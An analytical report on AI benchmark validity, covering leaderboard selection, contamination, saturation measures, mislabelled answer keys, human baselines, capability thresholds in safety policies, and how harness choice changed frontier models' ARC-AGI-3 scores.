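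LMArena promised to mark some ratings as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, and developers can apply the same principle to any benchmark by choosing the version on one set of items and reporting its score on another. But if one of the 27 variants is really better at pleasing Arena's voters, it will keep its lead even with fresh votes. LMArena regards helping developers find that model as a service, which is reasonable if voters' preferences are the target. The argument is weaker if the developer then cites the rating as evidence of reasoning.

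Readers can't tell from a published score how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues found out only because they collected Arena comparisons in which the unreleased models appeared. For tests that companies run internally, readers depend on the developer to disclose the number.

### Does each system need its own validation?

Suppose one model scores 90% on GSM8K because it can solve word problems, and another gets the same score because it has memorised the test. The score is good evidence of ability only for the first model. In *Measuring the Ruler*, a 2026 conference paper, Sebastian Schmon argues that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's capability only once someone has validated it for that system, because the same score may warrant different conclusions about systems with different training histories. He uses MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as examples.

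Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short Validity Transfer Report, which states the assumptions behind applying a benchmark to a system. For GSM8K, one assumption would be that the system hasn't trained on the test problems. Another might be that it hasn't trained on so many similar problems that success no longer indicates wider reasoning ability.

A benchmark's creators can state these assumptions, but they can't know whether a model released two years later will satisfy them. The model's developer would have to supply that information. Angulo and colleagues offer a form to accompany each reported score. It records which groups of items the score covers, how much effort went into getting answers from the model, what the evaluators did about contamination, and whether they can generate new items. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry. In their audit of 41 documents from developers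 and researchers, only 13% reported the effort spent on getting answers, and none dealt with every route by which answers can reach a model. Their two coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

Taken literally, Schmon's condition would make it very difficult to compare developers, because every new version of a model is a new system, and evidence gathered on the last version may not apply to it. Reynolds (2026) similarly argues in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* that even when each step from a score to a practical conclusion is justified, the chain can fail because the system or the conditions changed between studies.

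But people often compare test-takers with different histories. An examiner doesn't validate an exam separately for each pupil, and usually only needs to make sure that nobody has seen the questions. GSM1k did much the same for models, giving a fair comparison of how well they solved new word problems although many of their developers kept the training data secret. When a fresh test is available, this kind of comparison doesn't require developers to disclose their training data.

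A model that has practised one type of test keeps that advantage on a fresh test of the same type. Disclosing the practice doesn't solve this problem, because evaluators who know that a developer used 600,000 practice problems still can't tell how many points to subtract. To compare reasoning ability, they have to give the models equal practice, where they can, or test them on different tasks that call for the same capability. Schmon is best read as allowing comparison but requiring such evidence whenever a difference in training could change the conclusion.

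Models may keep their ranking even when their scores change, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports that models kept almost the same order on 264,761 paraphrased questions, with a rank correlation above 0.9. This suggests that wording has little effect on the ranking, but the ranking may still reflect preparation, because models that have practised the task keep their advantage when the questions are reworded. Giving models equal training did change the order, as did marking leaked items wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* also warns that training aimed at a benchmark can spoil its ranking of models.

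### When preparation is progress

People also acquire abilities by training for particular tasks. A pupil who practises word problems for a year and then solves new ones has learned to solve word problems, and a teacher wouldn't mark the pupil down for practising. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar comparison with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal.

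This is a good defence of training on a type of task when the claim is about that type. The runners really were better at running in Mexico City. It is a weaker defence of broader claims, because models can practise far more than people. A pupil who has done a few hundred problems probably needs some general method to solve new ones. A model trained on 600,000 may have been trained on close matches for most of the problems anyone would put in a grade-school test, so its success is weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

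The gains can be narrow. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of data and raised Chatbot Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts with answers judged by another model, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard results don't carry over to the live site. Even so, a developer would have been wrong to cite the 26-point gain as evidence of greater general ability.

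Preparation therefore counts as progress on a task if the model gets better at new items, and as progress toward a wider capability if it also gets better at tasks it didn't practise. A developer can check this by leaving some items and tasks out of the training. For example, if a model learned to reason with quantities by practising word problems about shopping and wages, it should also be better at planning a journey from a bus timetable.

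## When is a benchmark saturated, and when is it solved?

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions about the meaning of contracts. Paralegals average 84% on it, and its creators announce that a score of 90% will count as solving it. Some of the official answers are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only 96%. In the first year a model scores 85%, beating the paralegals' average. In the second year a model reaches 90%, and in the third a model reaches 96%. Journalists could report the benchmark as solved each time. The best models' scores may also converge, whether at 96% or at 40%, so that the benchmark no longer shows which model is better.

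Passing the human baseline means doing better than the particular people who took the test, under the conditions they had. If a threshold is set in advance, as it was for ARC-AGI's prize, nobody can move it after seeing the results, but it is only as good as the reason for choosing it. The organisers of the Winograd contest wanted at least 90%, and systems that later scored 90% on the schemas still hadn't shown common sense. Once scores reach the ceiling, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. A tie between the best models doesn't show how good any of them is, only that the benchmark doesn't distinguish them.

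None of this shows that a model has the target capability unless the benchmark is valid. A model that answers by matching words in the question to words in the contract could outscore the paralegals, reach 90% and then 96%, and tie with ten other models that do the same.

### An index of saturation

Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They took most of them from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and added others to allow comparisons, such as between English-only and multilingual benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not yet near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Noise, faulty items or a limit shared by all current models can cause stagnation, and better models may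 end it. Neither definition uses human performance, because human baselines are often missing and models can still differ after passing them.

To measure saturation, the researchers compare the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items. S is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

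For a benchmark with 1,000 items, n^0.5 is about 32. If the first and fifth models score 95% and 93%, the standard error is about 6 points, R is 0.34 and S is 0.89. If they score 20% and 18%, the standard error is nearly 10 points, R is 0.20 and S is 0.96. The benchmark on which every model fails about four items in five is therefore rated more saturated than the one that is nearly finished. Scores near 0% or 100% have less random error than scores nearer the middle, so a two-point gap is larger relative to the error at 95% than at 20%.

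Readers need the scores as well as the index to tell saturation from stagnation, because the formula doesn't measure the distance to the ceiling. The researchers use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers update the questions regularly, the top models scored only about 79%, but S was 0.99. The researchers recognise that LiveBench has stagnated, and warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task.

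The index also depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5, which makes 1,000 items count as about 32. The researchers justify this by saying that a few very large test sets would otherwise dominate the results. With the usual formula, which divides by n itself, the benchmark with scores of 95% and 93% would have an S of 0.03 instead of 0.89. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when the researchers switched to that formula, and 48.3% did when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one finished.

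On Humanity's Last Exam, the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart, which gave an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22, or "low" saturation. Yet the paper also treats models as statistically alike when R is below 1.96, which would make these five alike. If the standard error is calculated from all 2,500 questions, the gap is almost nine standard errors.

### What the 60 benchmarks showed

Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14 of those. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years), but this trend was not statistically significant. When all the factors were considered together, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation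 uses the standard error, which shrinks as the test set grows.

Citation counts made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the benchmarks' age, and neither did a multiple-choice format. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by paid online workers, but they were also younger on average.

The finding that private test sets gave no protection against saturation has attracted attention because many people assume the opposite. The sample had only eight private benchmarks, compared with 52 public ones. If about half of each group is saturated, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 37 percentage points. A sample this small could therefore miss a large effect of secrecy. Even if secrecy has no effect on saturation, hiding the items can still prevent memorisation and so make the scores more trustworthy.

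Leaderboards were another weak point, since many are out of date or omit new models, and any snapshot ages quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* named ARC-AGI as one of the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but the paper's conference slides, from June 2026, cite ARC-AGI's first version as a case of stagnation that ended. Regrading can also change how close a benchmark appears to saturation. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation once experts had checked the grading.

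### How wrong answers lower the ceiling

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, the share was 57%. Some questions have a wrong official answer, such as a virology question whose official answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Others have two right answers or none, and some are unclear, such as one that refers to a missing "equation 16".

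Let e be the share of faulty questions, and g the share of those on which an able and honest system would still happen to match the official answer. The ceiling is then

C = (1 − e) + e × g

For MMLU, with e = 0.0649, the ceiling is 93.5% if such a system never matches a faulty answer, and 95.1% if it matches a quarter of them, as it would by guessing among four options. In practice the share it matches, g, can be much higher, because people and models can often work out the intended meaning of an unclear question. We therefore can't tell from a score of 94% alone whether a model is at the ceiling or a few points below it.

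Faulty answers change scores more reliably than they change the ranking of models. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but it shared first place with three other models, and the earlier rank came from a longer list of models. Only 43 sound questions were left, so the difference between 93% and 91% was a single question.

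A larger gap between models would remain after such corrections. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, removing 125 questions with suspect answers raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points. The ranking changed only for two models that had been tied and no longer were. An AI model did the audit, with a second reviewer instructed to defend the official answers, and clinicians have not yet confirmed the results.

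A benchmark can also be close to its ceiling while its scores look low. *ImageNet-Hard* collects images that earlier models had failed to classify, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that about 36% of its labels are wrong according to human annotators. A system that named every image correctly might therefore score only a little above 64%, and someone who didn't know about the wrong labels would conclude that the system still had much room to improve.

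A score higher than a model could get by answering correctly is a warning sign. On some MMLU subjects, including formal logic, certain models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the official answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found a more extreme case in a reward model, a type of model that developers use to score other models' answers during training. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The labels may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

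Land and Bikel detected the labels by adding a ceiling for each item to the formula from item response theory:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is a model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new terms are c, the chance that a very weak model gets credit, and d, the chance that an extremely strong one does. On a hard but sound item, the curve rises toward d = 1 as ability increases. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models more often give the correct answer and get no credit, so a curve with d = 0 fits the data better. Land and Bikel fitted curves with d = 1 and d = 0 to the answers of 114 models and ranked the items by how much better d = 0 fitted. Of the 200 items ranked highest, 95% were mislabelled, according to an AI model that weighed the judgements of several others.

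Experts still have to check the items that the method flags. The errors also spread, because developers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K copied unchanged into later datasets.

### Is the remaining gap the model's fault?

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tackled this question for 15 older benchmarks that researchers widely regarded as saturated. They gave samples of the questions to leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Then they counted each model's errors again. The share of errors that the benchmark had caused is

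1 − (errors after cleaning / errors before cleaning)

On 300 questions from GSM8K, models made 10.1 errors on average before cleaning and 5.2 after, so flaws in the benchmark caused about 48% of the errors. That share was 77% for SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and 82% for SQuAD2.0, which tests reading, but only 10% for a set of Winograd schemas.

The GSM8K figures also show why subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% doesn't give the ceiling. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected 27 of the 300 questions (9%), but these accounted for only about five errors per model. The models gave the official answer to most of the faulty questions, either because they guessed what the author intended or had seen the answer before.

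Like the audit of physics questions, this one skipped the items that no model failed. A fuller audit also checks a random sample of the successes, as *From Small to Large* did. Suppose a model gets 930 of 1,000 questions right. Experts examine its 70 failures and blame the benchmark for 45 and the model for 25. They also check 100 of its successes and find that in two of them the model matched a wrong official answer, which suggests about 19 such cases among all 930. That leaves 936 sound questions, of which the model got 911 right, or 97.3%. Its true error rate is 2.7% and not 7%. (Two in 100 is a rough estimate, so the experts should check more successes if the decision depends on it.)

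Some of the errors that remained after cleaning were systematic. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need, correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Later models may not share the fault. But nobody would have noticed it on the original benchmarks, because people had blamed the last few per cent of errors on bad questions. As Vendrow and colleagues point out, researchers usually drop a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%, so developers have little reason to remove the last errors.

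### SQuAD and SuperGLUE

Language researchers went through this in the late 2010s and early 2020s. SQuAD, from 2016, asked systems to answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. SuperGLUE, from 2019, averaged scores on several tests of language understanding. The paper that introduced it, *SuperGLUE* (2019), reported that systems built on BERT, a language model, scored nearly 20 points below people. Less than two years later, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that this didn't mean AI had surpassed people on every task in the set, and suggested that harder tests might be necessary. Other researchers went further, calling performance superhuman and tasks solved.

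*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how human baselines were measured. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small part of the test set, as little as 3% in one case, while systems answered all of it. For one task, workers earned $3.60 an hour. On the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with those of others, so a worker who chose "in 1066" when the others chose "1066" did not get an exact match, despite having understood the question.

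Errors in the official answers made the comparison between humans and models even less reliable. One passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the official answer is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar examples might learn the pattern that led to the official answer. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and no good evidence for the opposite either, because nobody had made a fair comparison. By then most researchers had moved on to other benchmarks.

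### Losing the argument from failure

Unlike a high score, a low score can support a conclusion about a whole ability even when the test covers only part of it. If anyone able to carry out a dangerous project could also pass a certain test, a model that fails the test despite a serious attempt to get its best performance can't carry out the project. AI developers have relied on such arguments in their safety policies, citing failed tests as evidence that a model was safe enough to release.

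Once a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model isn't dangerous. Passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the test may be much easier than the real work, but the developer needs another reason to believe that it isn't. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automating AI research. To judge whether the model could do the job of a junior researcher, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its staff, who said that it couldn't.

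METR had a similar difficulty with the same model. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because the model failed too few tasks to show the limit of its ability. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Having two people each complete 50 new tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, and models might pass the new tasks soon after they were ready.

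When progress on a benchmark stalls, low scores still support the argument that the models tested know too little to be dangerous, though a new method can suddenly invalidate that argument for their successors. Wrong answer keys are more misleading because they can make the argument look sound when it no longer holds. If errors in the key cap scores on a biology test at 64%, a model that scores 62% has nearly mastered the test, but a developer who hasn't checked the key could cite that score as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

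## Has ARC-AGI been solved in the sense its authors intended?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce skill without intelligence. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat a person who has played a few hundred, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how much the new tasks differ from what it practised. On this view, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that efficiently learns skills and solves problems that it was not designed or trained for.

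His benchmark ARC-AGI, which he published the same year under the name ARC, tests whether a system can learn a rule from a few examples. Suppose a task gives three examples, each with two grids. The first grid has several grey shapes on a black background, and the second is the same except that one shape has turned red. In two of the examples, the red shape is both the largest and the furthest to the left. In the third, the largest shape is on the right and still turns red, so the rule is to colour the largest shape, not the leftmost. The test-taker then has to apply this rule to a new grid and get every cell of the output correct. The next task has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help.

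In the real tasks, a grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Most tasks have about three examples, and the test-taker gets two attempts. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children typically have before they are four, such as object, inside and outside, and small numbers. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

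This design controls two of the quantities in Chollet's definition, because everyone brings the necessary prior knowledge and gets the same few examples. But the score counts only correct answers, not how much computing power a system uses or how many similar tasks it practised on beforehand, so a system that learns slowly could compensate with more computing power or more practice.

### From brute force to o3

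The first large competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark's third version, reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. Programmers had written a library of simple grid operations, and the program searched for a combination that turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations there are 100 million possible sequences of four, too many for a person to search but not for a computer. Such a program would quickly solve the task with the grey shapes if its library included "find the largest shape", but the programmer who thought of including that operation would have done much of the work that the task was supposed to test.

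Larger language models didn't help much at first. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best score of only around 34% at the end of that period. GPT-4o, used on its own, got 5%. In the 2024 competition, a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on each task's examples before it answers.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on 100 tasks that OpenAI had not seen, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark, published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At the prices the foundation later applied, the first run cost $26 per task and the second $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.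 The gain of about 12 points therefore cost more than $450,000 extra over the 100 tasks.

The competition's Grand Prize required a score of 85% from an efficient, open-source system, so o3 couldn't win it. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allow that, since those tasks are meant to teach the format and the basic ideas. But the human testers hadn't practiced on them, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training.

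Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, and that ARC-AGI had never been "an acid test for AGI". Both statements are consistent with his definition. o3 learned most of the new rules from about three examples each, while earlier language models had failed even with enormous training sets. But o3's best performance required computing power that cost hundreds of times a person's fee, and the foundation has since required every score to be reported with its cost.

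### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on similar tasks

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. Some tasks apply several rules in sequence, and others use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. An average task takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits.

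More than 400 members of the public helped calibrate the tasks, and at least two people solved each one. The foundation therefore describes human performance as 100%, but this is the combined score of a panel, in which one person can solve what another misses. The average individual scored about 60%. A system that scores 70% is better than the average tester, even though it fails tasks that some ordinary people can do.

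The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. Commercial models did better with extra software. Chollet and colleagues report that a company called Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with a program that repeatedly had the model check and revise its solutions. This raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for under $8 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) presented this result as a triumph of optimisation. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an official score of 92.5%.

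The benchmark's makers suspect that part of this rise came from practice on similar tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent tasks in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions would cover most kinds of rule that a private task might use. The model could then solve private tasks it had never seen while relying little on the ability to learn something new, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

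Their evidence is a remark by Gemini 3 Deep Think during testing. Models receive ARC grids as digits, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses to display those digits. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. But the colour code has been public since 2019, and a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages. The remark doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of invented tasks, or how many points any such training added. A better test would present similar puzzles in an unfamiliar format, check that people find them no harder, and measure how far the model's scores fall.

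The first two versions of ARC-AGI can no longer separate the best models, whatever the reason for the high scores. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 20, 2026, ten entries are tied at 98.5% on the first version, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads on the second with 95.8%.

The Grand Prize has also been won, so ARC-AGI-2 is solved by the standard its authors set for the prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in the results announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's 24%. Entries had to run offline, without calling a commercial model, and the winning solutions are open source.

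### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. In one game, mentioned in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, players have to discover that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

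The paper names four abilities that the games are meant to test. In the maze, *exploration* would mean trying the keys to see what they do, and *modelling* would mean working out how the patrols move. *Goal-setting* would mean deciding what to aim for when the game doesn't say, such as reaching a particular square. *Planning and execution* would mean finding a route there and changing it if a guard gets in the way.

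The designers tried to exclude luck and prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers required that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. They published only 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would be less useful than it was for the earlier versions.

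This time the score includes efficiency. If h is the human baseline for a level, in actions, and a is the number of actions the system took, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%, although in practice the foundation stops a run at five times the number of actions people need. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that never completes the last level can get at most 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

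Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two testers completed every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so a score of 100% corresponds to a typical *successful* player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

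The paper also defines in advance what counts as beating the benchmark. An AI system has to match or exceed human action efficiency on games it is seeing for the first time, averaged across all the private games. At launch no model was close. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%.

### One model, two scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although OpenAI credited it with solving open problems in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". Earlier, the foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three recurring kinds of error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented these as faults in the models' reasoning.

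OpenAI found a different cause for many of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With both, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Since the model was the same, its low score had been poor evidence that it couldn't learn the games. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the foundation's later tests found an even larger effect.

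The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This doesn't show which model is better, because Opus 5's score is from the official leaderboard, which excludes the public games because they are easier. Under the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official ones.

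In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. Its standard harness let the model carry forward only notes it chose to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's best scores at any setting were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With both at maximum reasoning effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

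The harness affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, even with extended reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score (EconoTimes, 2026).

Later models show the same gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
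|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal, except for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from the foundation's results table. That table's scores for the other models match their adapter results. The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard harness but 2 points behind it with the adapter.

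### Which harness is fair?

The foundation originally wanted no harnesses on its official leaderboard. It argues in its paper that a future AGI won't need help designed for a particular task, and an early experiment supports this. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On one game they hadn't seen, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. A harness like this can contain much of its designers' understanding of the games. In an extreme case, a program the foundation released scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

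Other teams have reported very high scores with special harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. Their score of about 99% covers only the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation hasn't verified it. It shows what a well-designed method can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model would cope with an unfamiliar game on its own.

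Retained reasoning and compaction are different because nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3. Replying to OpenAI, Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He admitted that different settings make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

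The standard harness is still defensible. All models get the same interface, and everything they carry from one move to the next is visible, whereas the adapter hides the stored reasoning from the testers. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well if it takes good notes. Since ARC Prize accepts sponsorship from five leading AI companies, it also has a reason to avoid conditions that seem tailored to any of them.

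But the same interface doesn't necessarily mean the same conditions. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning from earlier turns, so a test that removes that reasoning partly measures how well they perform without it. Human players also kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is the closer match for testing a claim that a system learns new games as efficiently as people do. The standard harness is more useful for comparing how well different models perform with a plain interface that none of their developers chose.

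### Has ARC-AGI-3 been beaten?

No system has met the paper's criterion under the standard harness, where the best score is 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, which meets the criterion on the games tested. The foundation had already accepted in September that GPT-6 Astra "clears this bar". The criterion refers to an AI system and doesn't mention a harness, and an AI system in normal use includes its memory, so it is reasonable to read the criterion as allowing the adapter.

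A system can score near 100% without being as efficient as people on every level, because using fewer actions than people on one level can offset using more on another. ARC Prize also counted levels separately. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

Before the launch, the foundation predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because even a system that could finish a game would need much more exploration than a person. It now says that this remains true of brute-force methods, but that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. The failed prediction is informative because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. A system that succeeded by trying everything would have used many more actions than people, so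 Astra must have worked out the rules from relatively few.

Astra doesn't necessarily learn twice as efficiently as people. The testers had 90 minutes and received a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they completed, so they had almost no reason to avoid extra key presses, and trying a move was often quicker than thinking about it. They would probably have used fewer actions if each one had been penalized. Astra could reason at length before each move without affecting its score, because only actions in the game count. Neither the testers nor the models were told how they would be scored, but a model that thinks at length before every move already plays in the way the scoring rewards.

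Whether Astra plays "as efficiently as a human" also depends on which resource one counts. The best adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost more than 25 times as much per game. The higher cost isn't a decisive objection, because Chollet's definition concerns learning from limited experience, which actions measure better than dollars do.

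Another gap is that the criterion covers all 110 private games, but the scores for commercial models come from only the 55 that the foundation is willing to send to companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 for its competition, where entries run offline. Faisal reports that the best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The competition's $700,000 Grand Prize is still unclaimed. Tufa's entry is a different system running under different limits, so its score doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on those games.

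The other gap is that the foundation's analysis doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The criterion requires that a system is seeing the games for the first time, and Chollet's definition also excludes tasks it was trained for. The private games were designed to make such training less useful, so Astra's success on them is evidence of fairly broad learning. Its very different scores under the two harnesses also count against simple memorisation of the games, which should have helped it under both. But the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% took less than six months, and only testing on games in a really new format could show how much of it was due to practice.

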